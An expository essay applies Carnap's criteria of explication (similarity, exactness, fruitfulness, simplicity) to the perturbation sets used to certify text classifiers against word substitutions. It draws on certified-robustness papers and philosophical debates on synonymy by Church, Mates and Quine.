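# Carnap's criteria of adequacy and the perturbation sets used to certify language classifiers

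## Explication, perturbation sets and robustness certificates

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. Changes of wording that a human reader would hardly notice can alter its output. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated error rate, that the output on a particular text stays the same under every change in a stated set. The set often serves as an exact substitute for the looser idea of rewording that keeps the meaning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) proposed four criteria for judging such substitutes, which can be used to assess these sets.

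Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers to sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, then searched for word substitutions that would change the result. A classifier with ordinary training correctly labelled a review containing "finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Other reviews needed more substitutions. In one, the search changed fifteen words before the classifier erred, including replacing "looked very cheesy" with "seemed supremely dorky" in the description of a creature.

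Using a different method, the group trained classifiers for which they could often prove that no such flip was possible. Their best one had a certified accuracy of 74.2 per cent, meaning that it labelled that share of 1,000 test reviews correctly, with a proof in each case that no combination of swaps from fixed lists would change the label. The same type of network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of only 0.1 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89 to 81 per cent with the new method. These 2019 results are for networks that are small by current standards, but the form of the claim is general.

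### What a certificate proves

Write f for the classifier, x for a text and f(x) for the label that f gives it. The perturbation set P(x) contains x and all the altered versions of x that the certificate has to cover. The certified claim is then:

for every x′ in P(x), f(x′) = f(x).

Jia and colleagues build P(x) from word lists. For each position i in the text, a substitution set S(x,i) contains the original word and its allowed replacements, and P(x) consists of every text that results from picking one word per position. In their example, "best" may become "better", "made" may become "delivered" and "films" may become "movies". If those were the only alternatives, P(x) would have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members. For IMDB reviews, which are longer, they report a median size of 10^31, about the number of versions of a text in which 103 words have one alternative each. The largest set has 10^271 members.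 Nobody can run the classifier on all of these, so a proof has to bound its behaviour on the whole set at once.

Such bounds are usually conservative, so a text without a certificate may still have no harmful swap. In the IMDB experiment, the best classifier was still correct on 75.0 per cent of the reviews after a search for harmful swaps, so the share on which it withstands every permitted swap lies in the narrow range between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent.

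The claim as stated does not require the label to be correct. A program that labels every review positive satisfies it for every text and every perturbation set. *SAFER* (2020), which certifies classifiers against swaps from a synonym table, therefore requires y = f(X) = f(X′) for all permitted X′, where y is the correct label. Certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct.

Neither version of the claim mentions meaning. P(x) is a premise of the proof, which works the same way whatever the set contains. For example, *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that, for some texts and networks, replacing a single word with any other, even one that is ungrammatical or not a synonym, doesn't change the label. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies against a number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions. One deletion turns "not a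 good film" into "a good film", so a set of this kind can contain both a text and one with the opposite meaning.

Suppose the texts with the same meaning as x formed a definite set, M(x). A certificate would then establish robustness to meaning-preserving rewording only if P(x) contained every member of M(x). If P(x) leaves some of them out (omission), the certificate does not cover those texts, and the classifier may fail on them. If P(x) includes texts from outside M(x) (over-inclusion), the classifier may still be certified, but the certificate can guarantee an error. For example, if a classifier correctly labels "not a good film" as negative and the perturbation set contains "a good film", the certificate guarantees that the classifier wrongly labels "a good film" as negative too.

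A second proof could not compare P(x) with M(x), because M(x) is a fiction with no exact definition. Competent readers differ over whether "delivered" keeps the meaning of "made" in a sentence about films, and no rule of English settles the matter. Jia and colleagues say they chose the substitutions so that the altered text is "likely" to be grammatical and to keep its label, and they rely on earlier work in which human judges looked at similar swaps. That is an empirical judgement about the lists, not part of the proof.

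### Carnap's method of explication

Carnap met the same difficulty in his work on probability. Scientists understood each other well enough when they spoke of evidence "confirming" a theory, but Carnap wanted a formal theory of confirmation and had only this informal notion to start from. In the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described a procedure for such cases, which he called explication. It replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, that can be used in its place for a stated purpose. Österblom's doctoral thesis, *Broadening Explication* (2025), traces the method through Carnap's writings.

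An explication has two steps. The first is to clarify the explicandum informally, with examples of the uses one has in mind and those one wants to set aside. Carnap's example is "true" as people apply it to statements and reports, but not as in "a true friend". This step only fixes what the later replacement is for. *O explikaci* (Carnap 1968), the Czech translation of the chapter, gives Carnap's rough test of when the clarification has gone far enough. A speaker's meaning is practically clear to a listener if the listener can correctly predict how the speaker would interpret the term in most simple, ordinary cases.

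The next step is to specify the explicatum by giving explicit rules for its use, ideally a definition, within the system of concepts that the purpose calls for. Carnap held that, because the starting point is inexact, it makes no good sense to ask whether the result is right or wrong, but one can ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than some alternative.

His best-known example is the word "fish". In its older everyday sense it meant, roughly, an animal that lives in water, and it covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, for which Carnap uses the label *piscis* to keep the two apart: cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. As Carnap puts it, the zoologists did not correct a factual mistake about whales. They changed a rule of language, though factual discoveries gave them the motive, because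 animals that fit the definition of *piscis* have many further properties in common and animals that merely live in water have few. They could instead have given an exact definition to a wider concept that kept the whales in. It would have been closer to ordinary speech and would have supported fewer generalisations. (Österblom doubts that it could have been equally exact, since someone would have had to rule on animals that spend only part of their lives in water.)

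The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes a more recent case, the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. The definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto lost its status.

Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. It must be similar enough to the explicandum to replace it in most of the cases in which people have used the explicandum so far, though Carnap permitted considerable differences. The rules for its use must be exact enough to give it a place in a well-connected system of scientific concepts. It is fruitful if it helps investigators formulate many universal statements, which are empirical laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.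 Simplicity, both of the definition and of the laws that use the concept, matters least and decides only between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

Carnap's four criteria are all matters of degree. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, concludes from this that an explicandum may have several explicata, each more or less adequate, and that they have to be assessed by their intended role in the theory that uses them. *Piscis*, for example, suits a zoologist but would be inconvenient for a fishmonger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, he did not offer the list as exhaustive or as necessary and sufficient conditions.

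How much each criterion should count is less settled. Carnap wrote in a later reply to critics that greater precision was the only essential requirement, but several recent interpreters put fruitfulness first. Österblom thinks these interpreters misread Carnap, though he allows that giving fruitfulness extra weight might improve the method.

### A precedent: definitions of intelligence

Chen (2026) has already used Carnap's criteria to grade six technical definitions of a loose concept, intelligence, in the January preprint *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Chen wants a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and AI systems. The six candidates equate intelligence with IQ test performance, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and the ability to predict. Chen credits Wang with a similar exercise in 2019.

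For example, Chen finds the definition of intelligence by IQ tests exact in its wording and very fruitful in research on humans. Its fruitfulness for AI systems is doubtful, because a system may have trained on similar questions and a high score may not carry over to other tasks. The definition is also weak on similarity, because it implies that animals, infants and people who cannot sit the test have no intelligence. It is less simple than it looks, since testers compute the score as a weighted combination of many subtests and then adjust it to the results of other test-takers.

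Chen concludes that definitions based on prediction do well but fail to explain how predictions turn into behaviour and benefit. The paper therefore proposes an "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to gain from the predictions, and judges it the most satisfactory of the definitions. These grades are the reasoned judgements of a single author, who ranked their own proposal first. They give some reason to think that the criteria can organise a comparison, but none to think that another grader would reach the same ranking.

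Chen also adopts a rule that no definition may do very badly on any of the four criteria, however well it does on the others. This is stricter than Carnap was about simplicity, since he put the other criteria first whenever they conflicted with it. The rule is easier to defend for similarity, because a measure can be exact and easy to obtain but narrower than what it stands for. This is true of an IQ score, and could well be true of a list of permitted synonyms.

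### Perturbation sets as explicata

No published work appears to apply Carnap's criteria to perturbation sets, so the mapping here is an inference from two separate literatures. The explicandum is meaning-preserving rewording, a relation between two texts. The explicatum is membership of a text x′ in P(x), the perturbation set of x, which is also a relation between two texts. The purpose is certification, which means proving that a classifier's output does not depend on the choice among equivalent wordings, and such a proof requires an exact condition.

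On this mapping, similarity depends on how closely the members of the perturbation set P(x) match the rewordings that people accept as keeping the meaning. Exactness depends on whether the rules determine, for any text, whether it belongs to the set. The certified claim is a universal statement, so certificates count towards fruitfulness, though a statement about one classifier and one review is much narrower than a law of zoology. Simplicity applies to the definition of the set and to the proofs that use it.

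A researcher in the field might object that P(x) describes what an attacker may do, which can include deleting "not", and was never meant as an account of meaning. This objection is fair for the sets in *CERT-ED* and the any-word result in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, where Carnap's criteria apply only if someone reads the certificate as a guarantee about paraphrases. It is weaker against sets of synonyms, because *SAFER* calls the permitted replacements synonyms, and Jia and colleagues motivate their work by pointing out that the same changes do not fool humans. A set can also be an explication without its makers using the word. Brun observes that explications are everywhere in science and often go unnoticed because people take them for definitions. It is a separate dispute whether replacing a concept with its explication changes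 the subject, as P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap and as Schroeder and Preston (2019) still maintain in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*.

Carnap complained that philosophers ask what causality or justice is and start on an answer before they have made the question practically clear. The certification papers also give this step little attention. *SAFER* starts from a ready-made synonym table. Jia and colleagues describe only briefly what a swap should preserve, and they name grammar and the label, which are not the same as meaning. For example, replacing "best" with "better" in a film review keeps the review positive but weakens its claim about the film. By Carnap's test, the explicandum would be clear enough once one reader could predict, for most simple cases, which rewordings another reader would accept.

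## What "meaning-preserving rewording" covers before it is made exact

Carnap's subject, confirmation, shows why clarifying an explicandum too hastily is risky. "The evidence confirms the theory" can mean that the theory is probable given the evidence, or that the evidence makes the theory more probable than it was before. Carl Hempel combined several plausible principles about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these principles concern one meaning and some the other, and the result no longer follows when the two are kept separate. Carnap himself conflated the two meanings in parts of his 1950 book.

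"Meaning-preserving rewording" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to synonyms, sentences that are true in the same circumstances, remarks that serve the same purpose in a conversation, or texts that have the same correct label for some task.

### Four relations under one name

| Relation | Clear case | Clear non-case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymous words | "sofa" and "couch" | "actor" and "director" | "cheap" and "inexpensive" |
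| Sentences true in the same circumstances | "Ann sold Ben a ticket" and "Ben bought a ticket from Ann" | "Some critics liked it" and "All the critics liked it" | "Most critics liked it" and "More than half the critics liked it" |
| Remarks that do the same job | "Can you pass the salt?" and "Please pass the salt", at dinner | "Ann understood it" and "Even Ann understood it" | "The cinema was half full" and "The cinema was half empty" |
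| Texts with the same correct label, where the task is to sort reviews into positive and negative | "A masterpiece" and "I loved every minute" | "I loved it" and "I hated it" | "I loved it" and "It was better than I expected" |

Rewordings can be borderline for different reasons. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" fit the same prices, but "cheap" often suggests poor quality. If 51 per cent of critics liked a film, "more than half" is plainly true, but some speakers would hesitate to say "most". Whether "half full" can replace "half empty" depends on who is asking and why.

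A pair can stand in one of these relations but not the others. The two sentences about Ann and Ben describe the same sale, although "sold" and "bought" are not synonyms. "Sofa" and "couch" are synonyms, but "couch potato" is a familiar insult and "sofa potato" is not. The two requests for salt serve the same purpose, although one is literally a question about ability. "A masterpiece" and "I loved every minute" have little in common except their positive verdict.

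Whether two phrases should get the same label also depends on the task. "A masterpiece of horror" and "a masterpiece of comedy" should get the same label if the task is to separate praise from blame, but different labels if it is to identify the genre. Even sentences that are true in the same circumstances can need different labels. "He died" and "he croaked" describe the same event, but a program that flags disrespectful language should label them differently.

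The certification papers start from different relations in this table. *SAFER* starts from synonymy, while Jia and colleagues wanted swaps that keep the label. The relations are easy to confuse. Even if the words on a list are synonyms and synonyms preserve meaning, certifying a classifier on that list does not show that it is stable under paraphrase, because exchanging synonyms cannot produce every paraphrase. For example, no such exchange turns "Ann sold Ben a ticket" into "Ben bought a ticket from Ann".

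### Logical equivalence

Carnap tried more than once to make sameness of meaning exact. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), he distinguished the extension of an expression from its intension. The extension of "human" is the class of humans, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value. The intension is what a person grasps when they understand the expression. The intension of "human" is a property, and the intension of a sentence is a proposition.

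The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* supplement on Carnap explains how he defined sameness of intension for formal languages. A state-description contains, for each of the language's simplest sentences, either that sentence or its negation, and so describes one complete way things could be. A sentence is L-true (logically true) if it holds in every state-description. Two sentences A and B have the same intension, and are L-equivalent, if "A if and only if B" is L-true.

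Suppose that a language has only two simple sentences, "the film is long" and "the film is dull". It then has four state-descriptions, one for each combination of yes and no. "The film is not both long and dull" holds in all of them except the one in which the film is long and dull. So does "either the film is not long or it is not dull", and the two sentences are therefore L-equivalent. (To bring in connections between ordinary words, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried", Carnap later proposed meaning postulates, which exclude some of the state-descriptions.)

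L-equivalence is exact but too coarse. "The film is dull" is L-equivalent to "the film is dull, and it is either long or not long", and one can keep adding such empty clauses forever. Self-contradictory texts hold in no state-description, so they all have the same intension, whatever they are about.

Carnap wanted a finer criterion than L-equivalence because of sentences about belief. A person may believe one sentence and disbelieve another that is L-equivalent to it, because the equivalence can be hard to see. If the two sentences had the same meaning, exchanging them in "Ann believes that ..." should not turn a truth into a falsehood.

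### Intensional isomorphism

Carnap therefore introduced a stricter relation, intensional isomorphism, in the same book. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they have the same structure and their corresponding parts are L-equivalent. "The attorney bought a sofa" and "the lawyer bought a couch" are isomorphic if "attorney" is L-equivalent to "lawyer" and "sofa" to "couch". The sentences about Ann and Ben are not isomorphic, because "sold" and "bought" are not L-equivalent.

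Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, explain that Carnap was responding to the paradox of analysis. If "brother" means "male sibling", then "all brothers are male siblings" should mean the same as "all brothers are brothers", yet only the first sentence could be informative. Carnap could reply that the sentences have the same intension but different structures, because one uses the compound phrase "male siblings" where the other uses the single word "brothers".

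Intensional isomorphism has the same form as the perturbation sets that Jia and colleagues build from word lists. Both keep the structure of the text fixed and allow each word to be replaced only by a permitted counterpart. The parallel is an inference, and it is imperfect because the lists allow looser matches, such as "better" for "best". But it means objections to Carnap's relation may also apply to the sets.

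The logician Alonzo Church thought the relation too loose in one respect and too strict in another. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, asks the reader to imagine a language with two simple predicates of positive whole numbers:

- P applies to n if n is less than 3.
- Q applies to n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.

By Fermat's Last Theorem, proved only in the 1990s, P and Q necessarily apply to the same numbers, 1 and 2. They are L-equivalent, so exchanging them gives an isomorphic sentence. But someone who understood both predicates could believe that Q applies to a number to which P does not, so they are not synonyms. Conversely, "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" ought to be interchangeable, but exchanging them does not give an isomorphic sentence, because one is a single word and the other is a phrase.

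Church's replacement, synonymous isomorphism, requires the corresponding parts to be synonyms and allows a word to be swapped with a synonymous phrase. This corrects both faults, but it takes the synonymy of the parts as given. A logician can stipulate synonymy by rule in an artificial language, but English has no such rules. Church admits in a note that he had to decide more or less arbitrarily that "fortnight" means a period of fourteen days and not a period of two weeks, because dictionaries disagree or leave the point open. The compilers of a synonym table have to make many such decisions.

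### Mates's objection

Benson Mates had already raised a more general difficulty in 1950, in a short passage of his paper *Synonymity*. With the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* uses, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "lawyers are wealthy" and "attorneys are wealthy" are intensionally isomorphic.
2. Then two longer sentences are isomorphic as well: (a) "Whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy" and (b) "Whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy."
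3. Nobody doubts (a).
4. If isomorphic sentences had the same meaning, it would follow that nobody doubts (b).
5. But someone may well doubt (b), and some philosophers do.
6. So isomorphic sentences can differ in meaning.

Mates pointed out that the argument works just as well with "synonymous" in place of "intensionally isomorphic". In 1954 Hilary Putnam, using "Greeks" and "Hellenes" as his example, wrote that anyone who takes the argument seriously must conclude that no two different words are synonyms. He then looked for a subtler principle about when one word can replace another.

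Church replied that Mates had misidentified the doubt. His argument relies on German having no single word for "fortnight". A sentence with "fortnight" and the same sentence with "period of fourteen days" therefore have the same German translation. If (a) and (b) differ only in these expressions, "Mates doubts (b) but does not doubt (a)" becomes a contradiction in German. Since the language one reasons in cannot matter, Church concluded that Mates did not really doubt (b). In Church's view, Mates doubted a claim about English phrases, namely that everyone who fits the description containing "fortnight" also fits the description containing "period of fourteen days".

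Church never explained how a person who understands English could have even that doubt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges in a largely sympathetic account. Tyler Burge objected in 1978 that a doubt about the phrase would be a doubt about attorneys after all, because it is a truism that a person fits the description "is an attorney" if and only if that person is an attorney. The encyclopedia answers that one can rely on the truism only if one knows what "attorney" means in English.

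Rattan and Durand defend a different reply, based on Gottlob Frege's theory of meaning. Frege held that a word normally stands for a thing and expresses a sense, which is a way of presenting that thing. In a report of someone's belief, the word instead stands for its usual sense and expresses a higher-order sense. A report of a belief about a belief adds another level. Two words can therefore have the same ordinary sense but differ in their higher-order senses. On this view, synonymy comes in several strengths, and Mates's argument affects only the weaker ones.

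Certification does not require deciding who is right. If sameness of meaning required two texts to be interchangeable in every sentence, and Mates's argument were sound, no text would have a meaning-preserving rewording, and a certificate would cover only the original. A useful explicandum therefore has to be limited to certain contexts. Film reviews seldom discuss what people doubt that others believe, but they do quote dialogue and mention titles, and replacing a word with a synonym there can make a true report false.

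### Quine's charge and Carnap's behavioural test

W. V. Quine raised a more fundamental objection in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that philosophers explain synonymy only by notions that are just as unclear. He was attacking the idea of an analytic sentence, one that is true because of its meaning alone. "No bachelor is married" seems analytic because replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" produces a truth of logic, "no unmarried man is married". But this explanation relies on the two expressions being synonyms, so it still leaves open what makes them synonyms.

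Dictionaries don't explain what makes expressions synonymous, because lexicographers record synonyms that people already recognise. Defining synonyms as expressions one can exchange without affecting the truth of any sentence is too permissive in a language without words like "necessarily". If the same animals have hearts and kidneys, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test despite differing in meaning. Adding "necessarily" to the language makes the pair fail, as it should, but Quine replied that the relevant sense of "necessarily" already presupposes the idea of an analytic sentence, which synonymy was supposed to explain.

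H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson answered in 1956 that this scepticism would also make it senseless to ask what a sentence means. If that question makes sense, they argued, then it also makes sense to ask whether two sentences mean the same thing.

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) describes a procedure using an imagined linguist who studies the German of a single speaker, Karl. By pointing at things and asking, the linguist can find out which ones Karl will call *Hund* (dog), which he will not, and which he leaves undecided. Quine accepted that these answers establish the word's extension, but he and Carnap disagreed over whether anything further could settle its meaning. Quine had written that without a definition of synonymy, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about".

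Suppose that one linguist translates *Pferd* as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, both translations fit the same actual animals. But a linguist can describe a unicorn to Karl, a German speaker, or show him a picture, and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. If he says no, "horse" is the better hypothesis. Carnap concluded that claims about meaning can be tested empirically, like any others in linguistics. A sceptic could reply that the linguist has to know which descriptions are of possible cases, and that this notion of possibility is close to the notion of necessity that Quine found unclear. But people with different theories of meaning can at least share the evidence the procedure yields.

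On Carnap's definition, two expressions are synonymous for a speaker at a time if they have the same intension for that speaker at that time. A list of English synonyms therefore generalises over many speakers. Carnap also expected speakers to be undecided about many cases. Karl, the German speaker in his example, can easily decide whether *Mensch* (human being) applies to the animals around him, but he has probably never considered whether it would apply to a creature halfway between a man and a dog. A reader may likewise be unable to decide whether a rewording preserves meaning, whereas a text is either in a perturbation set or outside it.

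Carnap meant the test to capture only what he called cognitive meaning, the part of meaning that bears on whether a sentence is true. He set aside emphasis and emotional associations, though he allowed that they can matter greatly to a listener. This would leave out too much for many classifiers. "He died" and "he croaked" differ only in what Carnap set aside, and a film review's label may depend entirely on its tone.

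In one of his notes, Carnap describes a method closer to the needs of certification, from a 1953 book by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess. Naess used questionnaires to ask people whether two sentences, in a stated context, expressed the same assertion to them, and whether they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one and reject the other. Carnap took the results as strong support for his view that claims about meaning are testable.

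The 1955 paper ends with a robot that can observe objects and use a language. It has one input for objects, another for descriptions and a third for a predicate, and it answers yes or no or abstains. An investigator could question the robot as the linguist questions Karl, or could use a sufficiently detailed blueprint to calculate its answers, including how it would respond to a unicorn. Carnap considered calculation the more powerful method because it can give a general answer, while questioning covers only one case at a time. He thought physiology was not yet advanced enough to apply this method to people.

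Proving that a classifier is robust resembles Carnap's calculation from the blueprint, because the proof uses the details of the network. But which texts belong in the perturbation set depends on how people understand them, and the available evidence about that is still mostly the kind that Karl and Naess's respondents provide.

### Approximate paraphrase

Carnap reports that Quine and Morton White expected any explication of notions such as synonymy to be, at best, a matter of degree. Linguists have reached a similar view of paraphrase. In *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), Bhagat and Hovy contrast the strict equivalence that the logical definition requires with the approximate equivalence that linguists accept. They call pairs that meet the looser standard quasi-paraphrases and list 25 kinds of change that produce them. Most of what people call paraphrase is approximate in this way.

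If keeping the meaning is a matter of degree, a perturbation set needs a cut-off. Researchers can measure how far existing synonym lists depart from readers' judgements, but how much departure is tolerable depends on what the certificate is for.

### The purpose of a certificate

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a general definition of robustness in machine learning that makes this dependence explicit. Something is never simply robust. A target, such as a model's performance, is robust to changes in something else, which they call the modifier. One also has to state a domain, meaning the range of changes to the modifier that count, and a tolerance, meaning how much the target may vary. In their notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

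d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in the domain D,

where do(M) = m means that someone intervenes to set the modifier to m, d measures how far the target moves, and α is the tolerance. Nobody has to carry out the interventions. It is enough that the target would remain stable if someone did.

The certificates described so far fit this definition. The target is the classifier's output on a text, the modifier is the wording, the domain is the perturbation set P(x) and the tolerance is zero. If d is 0 when two labels match and 1 when they differ, the condition reduces to f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in P(x). Freiesleben and Grote add that robustness is trivial when no change to the modifier can affect the target. An example is the program that labels every review positive.

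Under the definition, the choice of domain depends on the application. Users of a certificate want to know which rewordings leave the output unchanged, but they worry about different rewordings. Spammers will write anything that still sells the product, so the operator of a spam filter is concerned with texts that have the same effect on the recipient, whether or not they make the same claims. For a program that searches contracts for particular obligations, it matters more that the original and reworded sentences are true in the same circumstances.

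All these users need the correct label to stay the same, since otherwise the certificate can guarantee an error. But sameness of label is not enough to define the explicandum. Suppose P(x) contained every text with the same correct label as x. A certificate for one correctly labelled positive review would then prove that the classifier recognises every possible positive review. Specifying that set exactly would require a perfect rule for telling positive reviews from negative ones, and anyone who had such a rule would not need the classifier.

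For film reviews, a common test case, we can clarify the explicandum by saying that one text is a meaning-preserving rewording of another if readers of reviews would accept that it makes the same claims about the film and expresses the same attitude to it. Replacing "films" with "movies" normally meets this standard, but replacing "best" with "better" does not, because it weakens the claim. Readers could reasonably disagree about replacing "cheesy" with "dorky" in a description of a film's monster.

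## How perturbation sets are defined, and how exact the definitions are

A proof about a classifier needs a condition that settles cases on which readers may never agree, such as whether "dorky" can replace "cheesy". Supplying that condition is the second step of an explication. Researchers have built these conditions from dictionaries, distances between words, counts of typing changes, regions of embedding space and lists of paraphrases written by a language model. The conditions are exact in different respects, even though they all look exact because a computer applies them. Some published descriptions leave open which texts belong to the set.

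### What exactness requires

Carnap used "exact" and "precise" for several qualities, which Brun separates. The rules for using the explicatum must be explicit, since otherwise there is no explication. They must also be unambiguous and free of contradictions. Brun reserves "exact" for the absence of vagueness, meaning the rules leave few cases undecided, and "precise" for the ability to draw fine distinctions. A temperature in degrees is more precise than "warm" because two warm days can have different temperatures.

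Vagueness and precision are matters of degree, so a somewhat vague or imprecise explicatum may be worth accepting for its other merits. But Brun holds that an ambiguous or inconsistent explicatum is inadequate, however fruitful or simple it may be.

Carnap wrote that the explicatum must be less vague than the explicandum, but Brun asks only that it be no vaguer. In Carnap's own example, *Piscis* serves zoologists better than "fish" because it leaves out whales, and Brun argues that it would still serve them better if it had just as many borderline cases. Brun also points out that Carnap sometimes allowed an explicatum to be synonymous with its explicandum, and synonymous concepts are equally vague. He concedes that nearly all other interpreters read Carnap as requiring the explicatum to be less vague.

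The weaker requirement is of little help in certification. "Texts that most readers would accept as saying the same thing" passes Brun's test because it is no vaguer than the explicandum, but it does not specify a definite set about which something can be proved. Certification also needs decidable membership. Checking whether a certificate covers a particular rewording requires a procedure that takes the two texts and returns yes or no after finitely many steps.

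A perturbation set can be exactly defined and still be a bad one. The set containing only the original text is exactly defined, and so is the set of all texts.

### Synonyms from a dictionary

WordNet is a database of English that gives the senses of each word and, for each sense, a set of synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe how attacks on classifiers use it. (An attack is a search for an altered text that the classifier gets wrong.) For the word in position i, the attacks pool the synonyms of all its senses:

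S(x,i) = {xᵢ} ∪ syn(s₁) ∪ syn(s₂) ∪ …

Here xᵢ is the original word, s₁, s₂ and so on are its senses, and syn(s) is the set of synonyms for sense s.

Chiang and Lee's example is a film review containing "I highly recommend it". The word "recommend" has the synonym "commend" when it means expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" when it means pushing for something. The list pools the synonyms for both senses, so the perturbation set includes "I highly urge it".

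This rule is unambiguous even for an ambiguous word like "recommend", because anyone with the same edition of WordNet will get the same list. A narrower rule would admit only synonyms for the sense that the word has in the text. Chiang and Lee use a program to identify senses when they examine the swaps that attacks make. If a perturbation set relied on such a program, its membership would depend on the program's predictions as well as on the dictionary.

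Researchers often combine the dictionary with a trained model. *Prototype Transformer* (2026), which proposes a new design for language models, tests robustness by replacing one, two or three words in a sentence with WordNet synonyms. The test keeps an altered sentence only if its similarity to the original is above 0.75, as measured by Sentence-BERT, a model that turns whole sentences into embeddings. This cut-off removes vagueness, since every sentence either scores above 0.75 or doesn't, but it doesn't correspond to any particular change in meaning.

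### Neighbours in an embedding space

Word embeddings can supply replacement words without a dictionary. Models usually learn them from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar uses end up close together. But opposites such as "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts. A technique called counter-fitting adjusts the embeddings to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

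Jia and colleagues used counter-fitted embeddings for the word lists behind their certificates. The neighbours of a word w, written N(w), are the eight nearest words, provided that they lie within a fixed distance. A language model then removes neighbours that do not fit the context. A neighbour w of the original word xᵢ enters the substitution set S(x,i) if

log p(passage with w) ≥ log p(passage with xᵢ) − 5,

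where the passage runs from six words before position i to six words after it, and p is the probability that the language model assigns to it. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the filter rejects a swap that makes this passage of 13 words more than about 148 times less probable, because e⁵ ≈ 148.

For a text of L words, the perturbation set is the product of the lists:

P(x) = S(x,1) × S(x,2) × … × S(x,L).

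Membership is easy to check. The altered text must have the same number of words as the original, and each of its words must be on the list for its position. An average IMDB review has 229 words, so the check takes 229 look-ups, even though the set may be far too large to write out.

Less visible choices also affect what the certificate covers. The counter-fitted vocabulary has 50,000 words, and a word outside it has no permitted replacement. A classifier could therefore be certified because it relies on rare words that cannot be swapped. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted those words from the IMDB reviews before passing them to the classifier. They also applied the language-model filter only in testing. In training, they penalised the network for errors on any combination of neighbours in N(w), whether or not the neighbours fitted the context. Each text therefore has two perturbation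 sets, and "the permitted swaps" could refer to either.

Chiang and Lee describe two further ways to build word lists, both using a language model, such as BERT, trained to fill in missing words. One hides the original word and takes the model's k most probable guesses. The other leaves the word visible and takes the k most probable words for that position. Both rules are explicit once the model and k are fixed. But they rank words by how probable they are in a sentence, and "The film was ___" has many probable completions that contradict one another.

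### From step-by-step swaps to fixed lists

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists from an attack by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. An attacker needs only one text that fools the classifier, so the attack came with a search procedure and no definition of the whole set of permitted texts. The procedure changes one word at a time:

1. Choose a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
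2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space and discard any at a distance greater than 0.5.
3. Rank the remaining candidates by how well a language model rates them in the current context, and keep the best four.
4. Insert the candidate that most increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

The search starts with 60 altered versions of the text. It then combines pairs of them and changes another word in each result, for up to 20 rounds. For film reviews, an attack that changes more than 20 per cent of the words counts as a failure.

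Each step applies to the text as it stands after the earlier changes, so one swap can affect which others are available. Suppose the text contains "a dull and boring film", and "tedious" is a neighbour of both "dull" and "boring". If the search first replaces "dull" with "tedious", the language model then scores "tedious" as a replacement for "boring" in "a tedious and boring film". The repetition may lower the score enough to drop "tedious" from the best four. A swap can also make new words available. Once "tedious" has replaced "boring", the search can replace it again with a neighbour of "tedious" that is not a neighbour of "boring".

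Jia and colleagues objected that this produced a "hard-to-define attack surface" and allowed the meaning to drift. A side calculation of theirs indicates how far repeated swaps might go. They linked each word in their vocabulary to its neighbours, then to those words' neighbours, and so on. This joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The context filter and the limit on rounds would block many routes from "good" to "bad", but the distance limit on each swap would not.

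The same calculation bears on Brun's requirement of consistency. If A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. So if neighbours had the same meaning, the chain of links would imply that "good" means the same as "bad", although counter-fitting is meant to keep such words apart. The contradiction disappears if neighbours are only approximately alike, as measured from a fixed starting word. This reading fits the linguists' view that most paraphrase is approximate, but it means that such a perturbation set cannot explicate strict sameness of meaning.

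One could define the older scheme exactly by letting P(x) contain every text that some series of permitted swaps can produce. The vocabulary is finite and the length of the text never changes, so a computer could in principle trace every series. Membership would be decidable, but nobody could complete the calculation for a long review.

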